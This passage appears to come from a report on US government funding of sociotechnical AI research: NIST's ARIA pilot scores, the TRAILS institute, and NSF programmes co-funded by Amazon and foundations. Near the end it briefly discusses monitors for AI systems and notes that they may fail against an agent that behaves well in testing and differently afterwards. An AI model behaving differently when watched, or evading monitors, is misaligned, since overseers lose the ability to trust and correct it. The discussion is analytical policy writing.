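NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index. It runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below it, so a reader can trace a high score back to the questions that caused it.

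The published examples cover three applications, labelled A, B and C:

| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest of the three above it. Below that, NIST mostly took averages. For application B the steps are:

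1. **Model testing.** Annotators' answers to five questions scored 2.00, 0.00, 5.00, 2.17 and 2.29. The average is 2.29. A script has no opinion of the application, so there is no user score to add.
2. **Red teaming.** Nine annotator scores average 3.75. Two scores from the red teamers themselves, for successful attacks and irrelevant information, average 3.34. The average of 3.75 and 3.34 is 3.55.
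3. **Field testing.** Seven annotator scores average 3.58. The field testers' five scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, and here NIST took the median, or middle value, which is 5.00. The average of 3.58 and 5.00 is 4.29.
4. **Overall.** The highest of 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 is 4.29.

For application C, the five model-testing scores were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Their average is 6.30, and neither of the other levels has an average close to that.

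Taking the highest score is a cautious rule, because good results at one level cannot hide bad results at another. An average of the three levels would have given C 4.16. But the rule also makes the overall score depend on how NIST calculated a single level's score. For B, NIST used the median of the field testers' five scores, which was 5.00, while the mean was 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46 and B's overall score by about three quarters of a point, to 3.55. Field testing would then have scored below red teaming, so it would no longer have appeared to reveal the most risk.

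### What the gap between scripts and users shows

Application A got its highest score in red teaming, B in field testing and C in the scripted tests. An evaluator who ran only the scripted tests would have thought A almost free of problems and C much worse than its users found it. These differences seem to support testing with people, although some of the gap comes from how NIST built the score.

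Annotators answered five questions about the scripted dialogues. For the other two levels, they answered those five and more, including whether the application gave low-value information. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a fairer comparison. Application A's average then rises from 0.72 on the script to 2.13 in field testing and 3.04 in red teaming, so people did bring out problems that the script missed. Application B's average rises only from 2.29 to 2.88 in field testing, and most of its published rise to 4.29 disappears.

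The question about low-value information looks particularly unreliable. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 on it in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Chatbots for planning trips, planning meals and discussing television would be unlikely to match so closely. The scores may reflect how NIST converted answers to numbers more than how the applications behaved, and Greenberg and colleagues listed more consistent scaling among the improvements they wanted.

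There may also be a selection problem. Under the design document, annotators were to answer questions about content only for dialogues that contained a guardrail violation. The pilot report lists 65 annotations about content and 391 about usefulness, which is consistent with that plan. If annotators followed it, NIST averaged scores from only the failed dialogues with scores from all dialogues, which would raise the field-testing and red-teaming results.

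The other part of B's rise came from the field testers, who gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. But their median score for whether it had revealed spoilers was 0.00, the lowest possible. So B got its highest score in the task that stands in for leaking secrets, mainly because people found its answers mediocre. Mediocre answers are a real product fault and belong under "valid and reliable", but a reader who saw only the 4.29 could easily mistake it for evidence of a leak.

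Application C has the opposite pattern, with a script score more than double its field-testing score. Greenberg and colleagues offered three possible reasons: users missed faults that annotators spotted, the application handled isolated automated prompts badly, or the script did not resemble the way people plan meals. The first can't be the main reason, because annotators also judged the field dialogues and, on the five shared questions, scored C at 6.30 on the script and 2.84 in field testing.

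The script seems a more likely cause. Several of its prompts are replies in a conversation, including a complaint that the ingredients contain no cheese. An application that received that prompt alone would not know which ingredients the user meant. Greenberg and colleagues also noted that C's high scores came from small samples. People who build scripted tests could learn from this that a bad script can make an application look worse than it is, as well as better.

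### The warning against comparing applications

NIST warned that comparisons across the table's columns "are not meaningful", because each column is for a different application doing a different task. A meal planner has to respect allergies and a TV chatbot does not, so a higher score could just mean a harder task. The table therefore does not establish that A is the safest of the three or C the most dangerous. NIST also did not calculate any margin of error.

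A fair comparison would need every application to do the same task, but even that might not produce a ranking. In the mathematics of measurement trees, one tree *T*₁ ranks at or below another, *T*₂, only if

*v*₁(*n*) ≤ *v*₂(*n*) for every node *n*,

where *v*(*n*) is the score at that point in the tree. Both trees must also have the same structure and use the same rules for summarising. Suppose B and C had done the same task and received the scores in the table. B did better on the script and C did better with ordinary users, so neither would rank ahead of the other. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering.

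Some users of evaluations will find that unhelpful, such as a hospital or school district that has to choose between two chatbots. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for such tests, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. A buyer could give more weight to the part of the tree closest to its own situation, such as ordinary use by people with allergies, but it would need far more data than the pilot collected.

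### What the pilot left unmeasured

The scores for the three applications are based on 196 sessions, 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Schwartz and colleagues had written in the evaluation plan that the pilot would be much smaller than a full evaluation, which they expected to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. By comparison, the covert-persuasion experiment, which three researchers ran with private money, assigned 3,160 people to groups.

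The Meal Planner was meant to test whether an application serves some groups of people worse than others, but 19 people are too few to split into groups large enough to compare. NIST also did not publish a fairness score. The design document included plans for scores on four dimensions of risk in the pilot, including fairness, and eventually on ten, but the published trees cover only "valid and reliable".

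NIST chose which questions measured validity after it had finished testing, and it plans to choose them in advance next time. Choosing them afterwards is understandable in a pilot, but it means the questions were not written with this score in mind. Greenberg and colleagues left formal validation of the index for future work, so it remains unknown whether applications with high scores do more harm in use.

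The pilot also did not measure actual harm. In the peanut example, NIST could see whether the chatbot suggested the wrong recipe and could ask the user whether she had noticed. It also asked field testers how likely they were to cook the meal, watch the show or take the trip, but it left those answers out of the index and did not track what the testers went on to do.

The pilot also didn't measure how often people raise a subject on their own, because NIST told field testers which task to do. The single-session persuasion experiments likewise guaranteed that the subject came up. A test like ARIA can show what happens when someone asks a chatbot about allergies, but estimating how many people are harmed in a year would also require data on how often they ask.

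The pilot also did not reach the third level of evaluation, which covers institutions and the economy. NIST had announced ARIA as a programme on "societal risks and impacts", but in the design document Schwartz and colleagues limited the first stage to risks that evaluators can see in a conversation. They said later work might cover matters such as effects on the workforce, if resources allowed.

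The pilot is therefore weak evidence for the first premise of the priority argument, that research can measure and reduce present harms. It shows that a federal laboratory can test several chatbots with scripts, attacks and ordinary use, and combine the results in a form that outsiders can check. Readers learned much more about an actual harm from the hospital audit, because it began with one widely used product and one suspected problem. NIST was trying to build something more general, which is slower and gives less striking results at first.

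### Staff, cost and follow-up work

ARIA appears to have been a small programme. NIST's slide presentation *ARIA Program Overview* named a team of 12. The design document also has 12 authors, four of them outside associates, mostly from universities. It lists what NIST had to supply, including the test platform, recruited users, scripts and trained annotators, but gives no costs. Greenberg and colleagues warned that this kind of evaluation can need a substantial investment before it produces anything, because people have to run the human studies and read the dialogues.

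The slides also gave spring 2025 as the date of the first full evaluation. In June 2026, NIST's programme web page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only the pilot and general documents about the programme.

More recently, NIST has worked to help other organisations run such tests. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (2026), published on September 18, describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. A month earlier, the agency released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI RMF calls for. The draft sets out a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and assembles a series of "events", as in an athletics competition, to produce data on what it wants to measure. It covers older statistical models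 and AI agents as well as chatbots. NIST took public comments until October 6.

This kind of guidance costs NIST less than recruiting thousands of testers, and a hospital that follows it can test the product it uses on its own patients. But the hospital has to pay for the testers and annotators. If each organisation designs its own assessment, researchers will also find it harder to combine the results and learn how common a problem is.

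NIST still tests AI models themselves. In July 2026 it launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* described as a way to test models on data their developers have never seen. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Keeping the data secret prevents developers from training a model on the test, a common weakness of public benchmarks. The programme does not measure what people do with the models' answers, which NIST set up ARIA to study.

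## TRAILS: a university institute funded by NSF and NIST

NIST also helps fund sociotechnical research at universities. In May 2023 NSF announced a five-year, $20 million award, partly funded by NIST, for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland leads the institute, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. The award is about 370 times NIHCM's grant to Obermeyer, but it pays for much more than one study, including students, new courses and public outreach at four universities.

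TRAILS is one of the National AI Research Institutes, a network that the 2020 Act requires NSF to support. Hal Daumé, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, directs TRAILS.

### How NSF chooses and pays an institute

NSF chooses the subjects first. In October 2021, NSF (2021) issued a call with six themes, one of which was "Trustworthy AI". It planned to make seven awards of $16 million to $20 million each. The timetable had four stages:

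1. **January 2022.** Teams sent in preliminary proposals. No organisation could lead more than two.
2. **May 2022.** Teams sent in full proposals. NSF usually asks three to ten outside experts to judge a proposal's scientific merit and its benefit to society. For this call they also judged what it would add to basic AI research.
3. **Late 2022.** Finalists had a "reverse site visit", in which the team goes before the reviewers to answer questions.
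4. **Spring 2023.** NSF announced the awards, and work began on June 1.

NSF had turned down an earlier proposal from Maryland, according to *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness* (Castillo, 2023). Daumé didn't apply the following year because applying was so much work. He told Castillo that the team had about four hours during the site visit to convince the reviewers to award them $20 million.

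NSF funds institutes through cooperative agreements, which involve it more closely than ordinary grants do. The money also comes in stages. The government had committed $2.25 million to TRAILS at the start and $17.2 million by September 2025, according to *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of federal awards.

Nearly 20 months passed between the call for proposals and the first day of work. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, six months after the deadline for full proposals. The award's abstract names social media platforms and autonomous systems as examples of what TRAILS would study, and does not mention chatbots. But an institute can adjust after it is funded, and at least three of the seven projects that TRAILS chose for small grants in 2025 were about large language models or other generative AI.

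The call also limited how sociotechnical an institute could be. NSF warned that it was unlikely to consider a proposal without a clear plan for ambitious advances in "foundational" AI, meaning theory and methods that do not depend on one application. Part of TRAILS's $20 million therefore pays for fairly conventional computer science. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes four lines of research, one of which develops machine-learning algorithms. The other three cover public participation in design, how people make sense of AI systems, and governance.

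### What NIST gets from co-funding

NIST paid part of the cost, though its announcement does not give the amount. Under the terms of the call, the winning institute would in return play a major role in developing measures, benchmarks, testbeds and certification methods, and work with NIST as a research partner. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said in the announcement (NIST, 2023) that the ability to measure AI's trustworthiness and its effects on people was limited.

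NIST needs such methods to put the AI RMF into practice, and its own ARIA team was small. By sharing the cost of an institute, NIST gained access to psychologists, legal scholars and education researchers without hiring them. Some help has also gone from NIST to TRAILS. In 2024 TRAILS funded a team at George Washington University to write a guide for students and faculty who build chatbots, and the team planned to draw on NIST protocols.

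### How affected people enter a design

The institute's central method is participatory design, in which people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. Daumé told Castillo that these people should be involved at every stage, from the first idea to building, evaluation, use and governance. In the hiring case, an applicant with a career gap might warn the developers, before they wrote any code, that managers hold such gaps against women. Recruiters could explain when they would ignore a score. Later, applicants and recruiters could suggest what to test and help decide when the firm should stop using the program.

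Researchers usually collect this knowledge in interviews, workshops and design sessions, and participants' influence varies widely. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a survey of such projects, includes one in which Wikipedia editors contributed to the specifications of a tool that predicts the quality of edits. In another, about predicting which children need state assistance, researchers observed and interviewed caseworkers, but the survey does not list the families as participants.

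Parents did take part in the workshops that *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024) describes. Researchers asked social workers, and parents whom the child welfare system had investigated, whether anyone should build models to predict risk in such cases. Both groups had serious concerns about the models and wanted to deal with the problems that had led agencies to use them. This is a good argument for participation, because a team that starts with the software is unlikely to reach that answer (the "solutionism" trap). But it is awkward for an AI institute, since NSF's call presented trustworthiness as a way to speed up AI adoption. Daumé's stated aim is more neutral. He wants people to trust AI systems as much as the systems deserve, and thinks people can trust them too little as well as too much.

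From 2006 to 2011, NIST hosted an earlier participatory project, in which computer scientists worked with the legal profession to design and evaluate software for reviewing documents in civil lawsuits. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) treats this as a rare case of robust collaboration in AI design and says it still influences legal automation. Lawyers already knew the task well and stood to gain from better tools, so they were probably easier to involve than parents under investigation would be.

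### One project from question to grant

TRAILS spends some of its award on seed grants for small pilot projects at its four universities. One 2024 project was motivated by disparities in schooling related to race and home ZIP code. According to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*, researchers at Morgan State and Maryland wanted to take AI tools that support good teaching in core subjects such as reading and mathematics and adapt them for music, art and physical education. Each grant in that round was worth between $115,000 and $150,000.

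TRAILS (2025) reported that by July 2025 the work had led to a series of further grants. The largest, $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton Family foundations, was at least 30 times the seed money, but it was for mathematics teaching, one of the subjects the project had set out to go beyond. The institute's account includes no findings on whether the tools improved teaching or reduced the disparities. For the priority argument, the project is therefore evidence that a small public grant can attract private money, but not yet that the grant reduced a harm.

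### Where the seed money went

TRAILS has announced four rounds of seed grants:

| Announced | Projects | Total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | 8 | Over $1.5 million | About $190,000 |
| **Autumn 2024** | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
| **July 2025** | 7 | Just over $750,000 | About $107,000 |
| **August 2026** | 5 | Just over $515,000 | About $103,000 |

The four rounds total about $3.5 million, roughly a sixth of the award. The first-round average looks high because TRAILS's *Call for Research Funding Proposals* suggested a limit of $150,000 per project. That limit covered only direct costs, but the published total may also include the universities' overheads. If it does, the drop after the first round is smaller than it looks. In the call, TRAILS also required applicants to plan for outside funding and expected each project to submit at least one publication.

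Few of the projects seem to use participatory design. Judging by the short descriptions that TRAILS and its universities published, only two of the 17 projects in the last three rounds clearly involve affected people in designing something. In one, from 2025, young people, parents and educators will help researchers understand how communities define AI literacy and what they need to learn about AI. In the other, students will help design a certificate in responsible AI for public health, which is a curriculum rather than an AI system (Ventsias, 2026). Other projects involve the public in different ways, such as recruiting people to look for flaws in chatbots or running experiments with potential jurors in copyright cases. A project on safer drones will rely on simulations.

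Not all of the $20 million is for participatory research, though the institute does some outside the seed grants too, and a paragraph in a press release may leave out a lot.

### What changed in the stated aims

When TRAILS began, the University of Maryland expected it to make AI practice driven less by technology and more by ethics, human rights and "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". In July 2025 TRAILS instead described an approach that encourages "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on "human rights and human flourishing". In August 2026 its theme was designing, governing and using AI in ways it said would "earn public trust".

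NSF changed its language in a similar way. In 2023 it presented its new institutes as part of a federal effort to handle the opportunities and risks of AI, and in 2025 as a way to secure American leadership. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that by then the administration had barred NSF from funding some research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. TRAILS therefore had a reason to change its wording whether or not it changed its research.

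The project descriptions suggest a good deal of continuity. The announcement that contained the new wording also included the study with families. In March 2026 TRAILS made 11 awards of up to $25,000 each to help "diverse stakeholder communities" influence AI, according to George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026). One of the August 2026 projects will measure trust in AI "across diverse communities". The older wording also allowed technical work, since the autumn 2024 round included algorithms for self-driving cars.

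One sign of a change in subject matter is that the 2024 schools project was explicitly about racial disparities, while none of the 12 descriptions from 2025 and 2026 mentions race. But with so few projects, this could be chance. If only one of the 17 projects was ever going to be about race, it had a 29 per cent chance (5 in 17) of falling in the 2024 round. The criteria for choosing projects would be better evidence. In 2023 reviewers were to consider whether a project promoted the participation of underrepresented groups. If TRAILS has since dropped that criterion, more than the wording has changed.

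### TRAILS among the other institutes

Seven institutes started in 2020, 11 in 2021 and seven, including TRAILS, in 2023. AIVO, the network's coordinating hub, now counts 29. Most develop AI for a particular field, such as farming, chemistry or cybersecurity, or work on the foundations of AI.

The round of July 2025 followed this pattern. NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and the hub. NSF renewed three institutes from 2020, which study machine learning, AI that helps pupils work in groups, and the design of molecules. Cornell leads a new institute on materials. The other new one, the NSF AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, led by Brown University, is the closest to sociotechnical research. It aims to make assistants safer, more effective and better at adapting to individual users. Its researchers will have to study people and assistants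 together, but mainly to build better assistants rather than to find out whom existing ones harm.

Going by the institutes' names and official descriptions, such as those in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), TRAILS is the only one of the 29 whose main subject is clearly the relationship between AI and society. A looser definition might raise the count to three at most, by adding Brown's institute and the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, which started in 2023. "Societal" is a little misleading in the latter's name, because its theme in NSF's call was using AI to make better decisions on problems such as pandemics. TRAILS's $20 million is about 4 per cent of the more than $500 million that NSF has put into the network.

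Counting institutes this way leaves out the sociotechnical work that the 2020 Act requires of many other institutes. For instance, an institute on weather and climate led by the University of Oklahoma studied whether forecasters would understand and trust AI forecasts. Nobody seems to have added up what the institutes spend on such work.

### When the award ends

The TRAILS award runs until May 31, 2028, and NSF can renew it for five more years after another review. The Federal Register's *Proposal Review Panel for Computing & Communication Foundations; Notice of Meeting* (2025) gives the schedule for one such review, at an institute called TILOS. The review took three days, in the fourth year of TILOS's award. Reviewers heard about research, education and work with industry, met students in private, and gave the institute written questions to answer by the next morning.

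TRAILS entered its fourth year in June 2026. An institute must submit its renewal proposal by the end of October in its fifth year, and a decision takes about six months, according to a summary of NSF's guidance in *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software. If TRAILS waited until its October 2027 deadline, it might learn the result only a month before its money ran out.

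The record so far is encouraging. NSF has renewed at least four of the seven institutes from 2020, and in September 2026 it renewed one from 2021. The only institute it is known to have turned down is Oklahoma's, which had "Trustworthy AI" in its full name. NSF did not give FedScoop a reason, saying only that it could make more awards if Congress provided the money. The institute's work on climate may have counted against it, or the budget may have been too small, so the rejection is weak evidence that NSF has turned against research on trust.

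Granted attributed the successful renewals partly to achievements that are easy to count, such as publications and technology transfers. But Oklahoma's institute had such achievements too. Students at just one of its partner campuses had given more than 100 presentations and won 14 awards.

TRAILS has no obvious alternative within the programme if NSF turns it down. NSF's latest call for new institutes was from August 2023. It had no competition open in September 2026, so no other university could propose a second institute on AI and society then either.

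## Three NSF programmes co-funded by companies and foundations

NSF has also shared the cost of AI research with a company and with private foundations. Partners add money, but they may influence what NSF asks researchers to study and which researchers NSF funds. The table shows three such programmes, including ReDDDoT (Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies).

| | Fairness in AI | ReDDDoT | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
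|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners** | Amazon | Five private foundations | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| **First call** | 2019 | January 2024 | February 2023 |
| **Total announced** | Up to $20 million over three years | $16 million | $20 million over two years |
| **Partners' share** | Up to $10 million | Not stated in the call | At least $5 million |

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems matters most to the priority argument, because through it donors who worry about catastrophic risk helped to pay for NSF research.

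### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In the first call, NSF offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, budgeted at $750,000 to $1.25 million each.

NSF's computer science directorate and its Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE) ran the programme together, but the call was for "computational research". NSF expected each team's leader to have expertise in computer science, and every project had to "show computational innovation". NSF suggested work on algorithms that adjust to differences between groups, proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, and statistical methods for detecting bias in a running system. Applicants also had to explain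 how they would test or deploy their ideas in real systems, which made it harder to treat fairness as a property of the model alone.

A team could have won money to build a fairer version of the hiring program, and perhaps to test how recruiters respond when it shows the reasons for its scores. A study of whether the firm needed the program at all would have been less likely to win funding, because NSF wanted the research to produce AI systems that people "readily accepted and deployed". Even the hospital audit might have had trouble winning funding, because making the algorithm predict something other than cost alone was useful but hardly a computational innovation.

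In May 2019, before the first proposals were due, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler attacked such arrangements in *Nature*. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) summarised his objection that companies selling AI have a stake in how people judge its fairness and were trying to shape the debate. He also pointed to Facebook's funding of an AI ethics centre in Munich and to an ethics board that Google had set up and then dropped. He wanted governments to pay for such research instead of hoping that industry would fill the gap "without corrupting the process".

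NSF replied that Amazon would have no part in choosing the winners, and that the programme supported basic research with open results. Amazon's staff could advise a team only if the team agreed, and researchers should not give the company anything they did not intend to share widely. The rules in the call were stricter than the reply suggested, because Amazon could not observe the reviews or see the proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category, and then the winners' names, contact details and budgets so it could pay them.

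Those rules deal well with the worry that Amazon would pick friendly researchers, but they do less about the researchers' own incentives. Amazon paid its share through a separate contract or gift to each team, so a researcher who criticised the company's products would have been criticising a funder. The call also mentioned Amazon's own research awards as another source of money, and one of the two meetings each team had to attend every year was in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, but rules about selection cannot prevent researchers from doing so.

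Benkler also proposed that governments require companies to share data, in protected databases, with publicly funded researchers. NSF's reply did not take this up. Such access could have been more useful than Amazon's money, since the study of software developers depended on confidential data from Microsoft. NSF's rules allowed Amazon to offer teams software and computing power, but did not require it to let researchers study its own systems.

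One round funded 11 projects at nine universities, according to ExecutiveBiz's *NSF Makes 11 Research Project Grants Under Amazon-Backed Fairness in AI Program*. For the last call, in 2021, NSF lowered the budget range to $600,000 to $1 million, to match the number of proposals it expected and the money it had. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* reported that this call led to 13 awards in 2022.

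Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) described one award from that year, similar to the hiring example, as a project across several universities to confront structural bias in hiring, which generally means disadvantage that comes from how employers and labour markets work, and not only from one manager's prejudice. Carnegie Mellon University won three awards the same year. In CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021), Carnegie Mellon professor Jason Hong gave examples of the harms that concerned people: computer vision that works worse for Black people, and advertisements for better-paid jobs that only men see.

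These harms exist now, and researchers could measure them. But the funders' announcements describe plans and give no result for the hiring project to compare with the 84 per cent reduction in bias from the hospital audit. The awards therefore show what NSF and Amazon considered worth studying, but do little to support the premise that such research reduces harm.

It is also hard to check what Amazon spent. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the budgets in its public list of awards include only NSF's part. Their total therefore understates the programme's funding, even though the programme supported research on transparency. NSF has since archived the programme.

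### ReDDDoT, with five foundations

NSF launched ReDDDoT with $16 million and five partners: the Ford Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, the Siegel Family Endowment, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Six NSF directorates took part, including SBE.

NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* call (2024) admitted far more kinds of research than Fairness in AI had. NSF asked for leaders with experience in responsible technology and did not require computer science. Universities, companies, community organisations, and state and tribal governments could all apply. Suitable topics included technology audits, codes of conduct, and ways for affected communities to govern a technology as it changes. A team could easily have proposed to work with recruiters and rejected applicants to study the hiring program.

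Most proposals had to concern AI, biotechnology or the prevention of disasters, so AI had to share the money with two other fields. In the end NSF gave more than $18 million to 44 teams:

- 21 received planning grants of up to $300,000, to prepare for larger proposals.
- Nine received up to $75,000 each to hold a workshop.
- 14 received larger awards, of up to $1.5 million over three years.

The number of teams overstates the number of projects, because NSF counted each organisation in a joint project separately. For example, four of the 14 larger awards went to one project on privacy in AI training data. The 44 awards cover 37 projects when counted by title, and 20 of those titles mention AI. The others are about subjects such as flood risk, phosphorus pollution and human waste management.

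Only two of the 20 AI titles refer to measuring what AI does. The research institute Data & Society planned to assess the environmental impacts of AI, and Georgetown University planned to pilot a way to measure the impacts of AI tools in government agencies. Most of the rest are about designing a system, teaching people or bringing them together. That fits the programme's aims, but someone who argues for sociotechnical research because it can measure and reduce harm would find few examples here.

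A programme focused on ethics and communities gave Texas A&M University money for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. People who work on catastrophic risk are also concerned with this subject, as they worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

NSF issued a second call on April 18, 2025. It offered $12 million for about 31 grants, with proposals due on July 8, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*. The summary no longer named any foundation. In 2024 NSF had aimed to empower communities "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations". The new aim was "empowering all Americans", which also appears in University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*. NSF (2025) published a new statement of its priorities on the same day as the call, and the timing was probably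 deliberate.

NSF now lists ReDDDoT as archived, which is a particular problem for the teams with planning grants. NSF paid them to prepare larger proposals, but they have no open competition to enter.

### What Safe Learning-Enabled Systems admitted and excluded

In February 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures joined NSF in a $20 million programme on the safety of "learning-enabled" systems, meaning those with a part that learns from data. Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy, which also funded the covert-persuasion experiment, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and classed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

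In the call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned about nine awards a year for two years, of up to $1.5 million each. It was interested in three properties in particular, which a self-driving car trained in sunny weather can illustrate:

- **Robustness.** The car should still drive safely when it first meets snow.
- **Monitoring.** If it can't, something should notice that conditions are unfamiliar and intervene before an accident.
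- **Interpretability.** Researchers may need to examine the car's neural network to learn whether it recognises pedestrians themselves or only the crossings where they usually stand.

Much of this is ordinary safety engineering, but some of the wording would be familiar to people who study loss of control. One failure NSF wanted to prevent was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", such as a car that drives skilfully to the wrong place. Unlike a breakdown, this fault gets more dangerous as the car gets better at driving. Researchers on catastrophic risk worry about the same fault in systems much more capable than a car.

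NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance. Suppose a program that reads medical scans goes from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. It makes half as many mistakes, so patients are safer, but its developer already had a commercial reason to improve it. People who worry about catastrophic risk have another reason to favour this exclusion, because they think more capable systems may be more dangerous.

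Some of them read it as a ban on any research that also helps developers build more capable AI. Others pointed out that it was narrower. A researcher who worked out how a model functions could still apply, even if developers then used the discovery to make stronger models.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That ruled out work on people who trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, as the red teamers in NIST's pilot tried to do. It also ruled out much of the research on catastrophic misuse, such as how to prevent a chatbot from helping a terrorist.

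Every applicant had to define safety in plain English, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how they would test this. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. The priority argument holds that research on catastrophic risk cannot meet the same standard of evidence as research on present harms. This programme funded only projects that proposed a test, though that requirement also favoured hazards that a team could reproduce in a laboratory.

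The requirement did not make the research sociotechnical. For the hiring program, a team might have guaranteed that its recommendations would stay balanced between men and women as long as the applicants resembled last year's. That guarantee could be sound without helping the ten women whom the managers passed over. NSF listed "reliability under human error" as one kind of safety, so a proposal could have included the managers, but it did not have to.

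### Whether NSF funded speculative research

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, an average of just under $1 million. At least four were about autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars and robots, and another was mainly about power systems. A University of Virginia team planned to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent the same failures. Princeton researchers wanted to build a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when necessary. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln shared a project with Augusta University, whose description of it, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, uses a collision with a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian as its example of a hazard.

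Two projects clearly concerned generative AI. One, at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, aimed to prevent "bias and discrimination" and to align AI systems with human values, so donors concerned with advanced AI helped pay for work on a typical present harm. The other, Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", was the only one of the 11 whose title mentioned the long term. Its researchers wanted mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended.

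Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, described an $800,000 grant awarded in 2024 to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, two computer scientists at Illinois. They wanted to detect when a language model gives false, inconsistent or harmful answers, such as an answer to a patient that might lead the doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Human judges are slow and often disagree, as NIST's annotators did. Zhao and Zhang therefore proposed measures that a computer can calculate from the answers. These use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that compares two distributions by how much must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

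Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes a smaller grant of $400,000. The researchers planned to combine control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine on course, with methods for proving that software meets its specification.

Most of these projects were not speculative when judged by Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions. The AI already exists, the harm could happen now, a team can test for it, and the worst outcome is a bad accident or a power cut, not the end of humanity. The Harvard project is a partial exception, but it too was about a kind of system already in use. Critics of public spending on speculative risks would therefore find little to object to in these projects.

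Some of the methods may still help with more advanced systems. A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions could be useful for a powerful AI agent as well as a car. It would be less useful against an agent that behaves well in testing and differently afterwards, because designers of such monitors usually assume the system isn't trying to evade detection.

The same donors paid for more unusual work when they chose the researchers themselves. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) records a $1 million grant to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who planned to study the extent to which a language model internally represents its user, and itself as a separate agent. NSF's call allowed for that kind of research, since it mentioned reverse-engineering the internal logic of models, but none of the 11 project summaries from the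 first round does.

### Doubts among supporters of catastrophic-risk research

Some supporters of research on catastrophic risk had expected this. In early 2022, a year before the call, a group of them organised responses to an NSF request for ideas, hoping the agency would choose AI safety as a topic in a different programme. Others who shared their worries about AI thought NSF money could do more harm than good.

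The doubters mainly feared that NSF would fund something called "AI safety" that had little to do with the problem they cared about. They said that well-qualified reviewers might not understand the problem, and that established academics in neighbouring fields would win grants by relabelling their existing work. They also said that private donors already had more money than good applicants to fund, and could decide much faster than NSF, which takes about six months. One said that people he knew in the field who had accepted government grants seemed to regret it, because the money had distorted their research. He also worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI might encourage a race to build it.

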